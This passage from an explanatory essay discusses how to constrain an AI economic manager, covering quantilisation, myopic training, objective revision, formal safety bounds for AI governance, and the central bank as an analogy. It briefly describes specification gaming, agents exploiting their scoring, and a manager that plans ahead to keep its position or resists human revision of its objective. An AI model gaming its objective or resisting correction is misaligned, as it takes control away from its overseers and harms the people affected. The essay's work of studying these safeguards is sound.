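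Experiments give the method some support. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested it on three simulated tasks with faulty objectives. Under full optimisation, a car rewarded for moving right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilisation did better than full optimisation on the true objective in all three tasks. Compared with imitation of human players, it did substantially better only in the hopping task and somewhat worse in the other two. A government could find that a system trained to imitate competent officials was nearly as useful as a quantiliser and easier to trust.

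The theoretical guarantee has conditions too. Carey shows that it requires an upper limit on any benefit the objective fails to measure, and human examples that handle unmeasured matters adequately. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trustworthy set of actions would come from. A set drawn from past welfare policies, an obvious source, would include Robodebt's income averaging, which officials themselves chose and which would rank highly on expected savings.

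*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that weakening a system's optimisation would probably not add enough safety to justify the lost performance, because it limits the system's planning everywhere. It describes more favourably the option of training a system only on short-term results while people give or withhold approval. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, this method prevented language-model agents from exploiting their scoring over several steps. An economic manager trained this way would have less reason to plan years ahead to keep its position, but someone else would have to judge how each policy would affect pensions or children in twenty years.

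### Revising the objective

A government could also keep revising the objective as circumstances change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can gain steadily from a series of incomplete objectives. Each objective must include the things that would benefit people most at that point, relative to the resources those things use, and the machine must not change the world too much between revisions.

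In the earlier economy with 100 units of resources, welfare is highest at 50 units of consumption and 50 of health. Suppose consumption has reached 49 and the manager can raise it by 10 units a year. If the government reviews the objective annually, the manager can at worst reach 59 and 41 before the government tells it to favour health. Welfare is then 7.79, close to the maximum of 7.82. If the government reviews the objective every five years, the manager can reach 99 and 1, where welfare is 4.60. The danger depends on the speed of change multiplied by the time between reviews, so the speed limit must be stricter if the government can review only rarely.

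The proof assumes the manager wastes nothing, so it takes resources from health only to put them into consumption. Real cuts often destroy value. For example, stopping a tenant's £100 payment might lead to an eviction that costs the tenant and the council thousands. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that if waste is possible, the only choice guaranteed not to lower welfare is to switch the manager off immediately. If people repeatedly revise the manager's objective, choosing the right one each time, and the manager leaves everything the objective omits unchanged at each stage, they reach the best possible state. People must also keep the power to revise the objective, so the manager needs a reason to accept their revisions. "The Off-Switch Game" studies this problem.

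### Can mathematics guarantee safe government?

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, look for a guarantee that holds before the system makes any decision. Their examples of decisions include setting tax rates and public spending. In slides about the paper, they describe government's two roles as predicting the effects of each course of action and selecting the one that maximises social welfare.

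They give every person $i$ a utility $u_i(s)$ in each state $s$ of society, and combine these using

$$W_q(s) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i(s)^q\right)^{1/q},$$

where $N$ is the number of people. When $q$ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and lower values give more weight to people who are badly off. For the earlier incomes of 2, 8, 10, 10 and 20, it gives 10 when $q$ is 1 and 5.7 when $q$ is −1. An agent is aligned, on their definition, if it always takes the actions that maximise the expected total of $W_q$ over all future periods, with each period counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. It is approximately aligned if it always comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable total.

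Their planner uses a model of society to simulate the results of each available action, asks a sample of citizens to rate the predicted states, and chooses the action with the best estimated future. The existence theorem states that an approximately aligned policy exists if the model is accurate enough in every state and for every action:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat{p}) < \frac{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^4}{8\,\Delta W^2}.$$

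$D_{KL}$ measures how far the model's predicted probabilities $\hat{p}$ are from the true ones $p$, and is zero when they match. $\Delta W$ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible totals.

Suppose each person's utility can vary by 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.95. The total can then vary by 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. If the government accepts a shortfall $\varepsilon$ of 1, which is 5 per cent of that range, the permitted error is

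$$\frac{1^2 \times 0.05^4}{8 \times 20^2} \approx 0.00000000195,$$

or about 2 in a billion. In more familiar terms, no predicted probability could be wrong by more than about 3 in 100,000. If a tax rise really had a 50 per cent chance of causing a recession, the model would have to put the chance between 49.997 and 50.003 per cent. Estimating a probability that precisely from experience would take roughly 256 million comparable tax rises.

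A less accurate model might still succeed, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is also stricter than it needs to be. Any policy would keep the shortfall within 20, yet the formula still requires predicted probabilities to be accurate to about 6 in 10,000 to guarantee that limit. A shorter horizon loosens the requirement. With $\gamma$ at 0.5 and an allowed shortfall of 5 per cent of the range, errors of 0.3 percentage points are acceptable, but harm ten periods away then counts for only a thousandth of its size.

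The amount of computation required is a further obstacle. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, the paper's formula requires the planner to look at least 158 periods ahead. Even with only two options per period, each simulated once, it would have to consider more than $10^{47}$ futures. Berdoz and Wattenhofer accept that the planner needs a lot of computation and that models this accurate do not exist, and they think such policies are unlikely to be a primary tool for social decisions.

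They therefore propose something less ambitious, which is to let any AI system choose policies but block destructive ones. An action is destructive if it may lead to a state from which even the best possible policy could not deliver a future total of at least $\omega$, a minimum chosen in advance. The filter allows an action only if its estimated value is at least

$$\gamma\omega + U_{\max} + \alpha,$$

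where $U_{\max}$ is the most welfare that one period can provide. Including $U_{\max}$ prevents a brief boom from hiding a ruined future. The safety margin $\alpha$ grows when the model is less accurate or the sample of citizens is smaller.

This method tolerates larger errors. With utilities between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ again at 0.95, the margin must be at least 8 on the 20-point scale if the model's probabilities may be wrong by one percentage point. If they may be wrong by about 2.4 percentage points, the margin is so large that no action passes and the system stops making decisions. Someone would then have to keep the payments going, as after a shutdown.

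The filter checks only whether recovery is possible, not whether it will happen. If a manager cuts child benefit, a better policy could restore it next year, so the filter may allow the cut. The cut could pass the same test every year without the manager ever restoring the money. When welfare is measured as an average, the filter may also allow a policy that leaves a few per cent of the population destitute, because the average would fall too little for the filter to block it.

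Both results assume that the population and everyone's preferences stay the same, so, like the AI Economist's simulations, they do not cover policies that remove the poorest people from the count. The theorems also exclude the rule based only on the worst-off person's welfare, because a sample of citizens would probably miss that person. In a country of 20 million, a random sample of 1,000 has a 1 in 20,000 chance of including them. The model also assumes that people can observe and judge the whole state of society. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that this is a practical limitation, that preferences may change, and that nobody can measure the model's accuracy exactly without already knowing how society works.

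### The Human Utility Factor

Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes a limit based on the condition of the whole economy. Kandasamy, an independent researcher, designed it to govern automation, but it would also be a natural objective for an economic manager. It multiplies three parts:

$$\text{HUF} = A \times W \times E.$$

Agency ($A$) depends on working time, employment and whether pay reaches a living wage. Wellbeing ($W$) depends on time for family and rest, and economic stability ($E$) depends on income per head, inequality and employment. If any of them falls to zero, so does the whole score, which Kandasamy presents as a way to stop one part from compensating for another.

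In the simulations, this works only near zero. Kandasamy trained software agents representing government, industry and the population, with the score as their only reward. In the version based on the United States, the agents automated 30 to 40 hours of a 40-hour working week. Wellbeing rose from 1 to between 2.0 and 2.4 because people had more free time, while agency fell from about 0.95 to between 0.65 and 0.75 because wages dropped below the living wage. With values of 2.2, 0.7 and 1, the score is 1.54, well above its starting value of about 0.9. The score rose even though people lost agency, which is the kind of proxy failure Kandasamy designed it to prevent, although this happened only in a small simulated economy.

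Kandasamy concludes that a redistribution requirement must be separate from the score. It would set a minimum for $\alpha + \beta$, the share of the hours saved by automation that goes to family time and rest. Keeping the requirement separate is sensible, because no gain in the score can then make up for breaking it. But this requirement does not fix the problem found in the simulations. In the paper's equations, wages depend on how much work firms automate and how much of the gain goes to the owners of capital, not on $\alpha + \beta$. In the case based on Canada, Kandasamy recommends automating 20 hours a week. With the paper's printed settings, wages then fall to 72 per cent of their original level, below the living wage of 85 per cent. A minimum for people's income would protect them more directly.

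A legislature would also need to know which threshold to put into law, and the value is uncertain. The article gives about 0.42 for the United States, but its formula and printed settings give about 0.24. Calculating the threshold from the full score, with equal shares for family time and rest, gives about 0.20.

### Central banks

Independent central banks are the closest working example of giving an institution limited authority over the economy. In the United Kingdom, the government sets the Bank of England an objective, currently 2 per cent inflation, and must confirm or revise it at least once a year. A nine-member committee pursues that objective mainly by setting one interest rate. The Office for National Statistics calculates inflation, so the Bank does not measure its own success. The committee publishes its votes and reasons, and if inflation is more than one percentage point from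 the target, the governor must explain why in an open letter to the chancellor.

The law also lets the Treasury give the Bank orders on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances. An order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. No government has used this power. The arrangement combines a short list of instruments, independent statistics, regular revision of the objective and a temporary Treasury override.

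The evidence on results is fairly good but disputed. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no clear cost to growth or employment. But countries whose voters dislike inflation may be more likely to have both independent central banks and low inflation. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron controlled for more differences between countries and found that independence mattered little. Even with good institutions, inflation can far exceed its target. British inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, partly because energy prices had soared.

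Political control can do harm too. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 and pressed for lower interest rates while inflation was rising. Official inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022. A government that could replace an AI manager's objective at any moment might do so to win an election, so its power to override the system also needs limits.

Central banks are a weaker guide to taxes and benefits. Inflation is easier to measure than how well people live, and economists broadly agree that very high inflation is bad. Interest rates affect everyone with a loan or savings, while a benefits decision can remove a single family from the register. The people who set interest rates can also notice and respond to problems outside their target, such as a failing bank, without waiting for a new formula.

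Their authority has also grown beyond the original design. After the financial crisis, when interest rates were close to zero, the Bank of England began creating money to buy bonds, with the Treasury's approval. Its purchases eventually reached £895 billion. They probably helped the economy, but they also raised the price of assets that richer households were more likely to own. An AI economic manager allowed to set only one tax rate could likewise gain new powers during an emergency, when parliament would have the least time to decide how to limit them.
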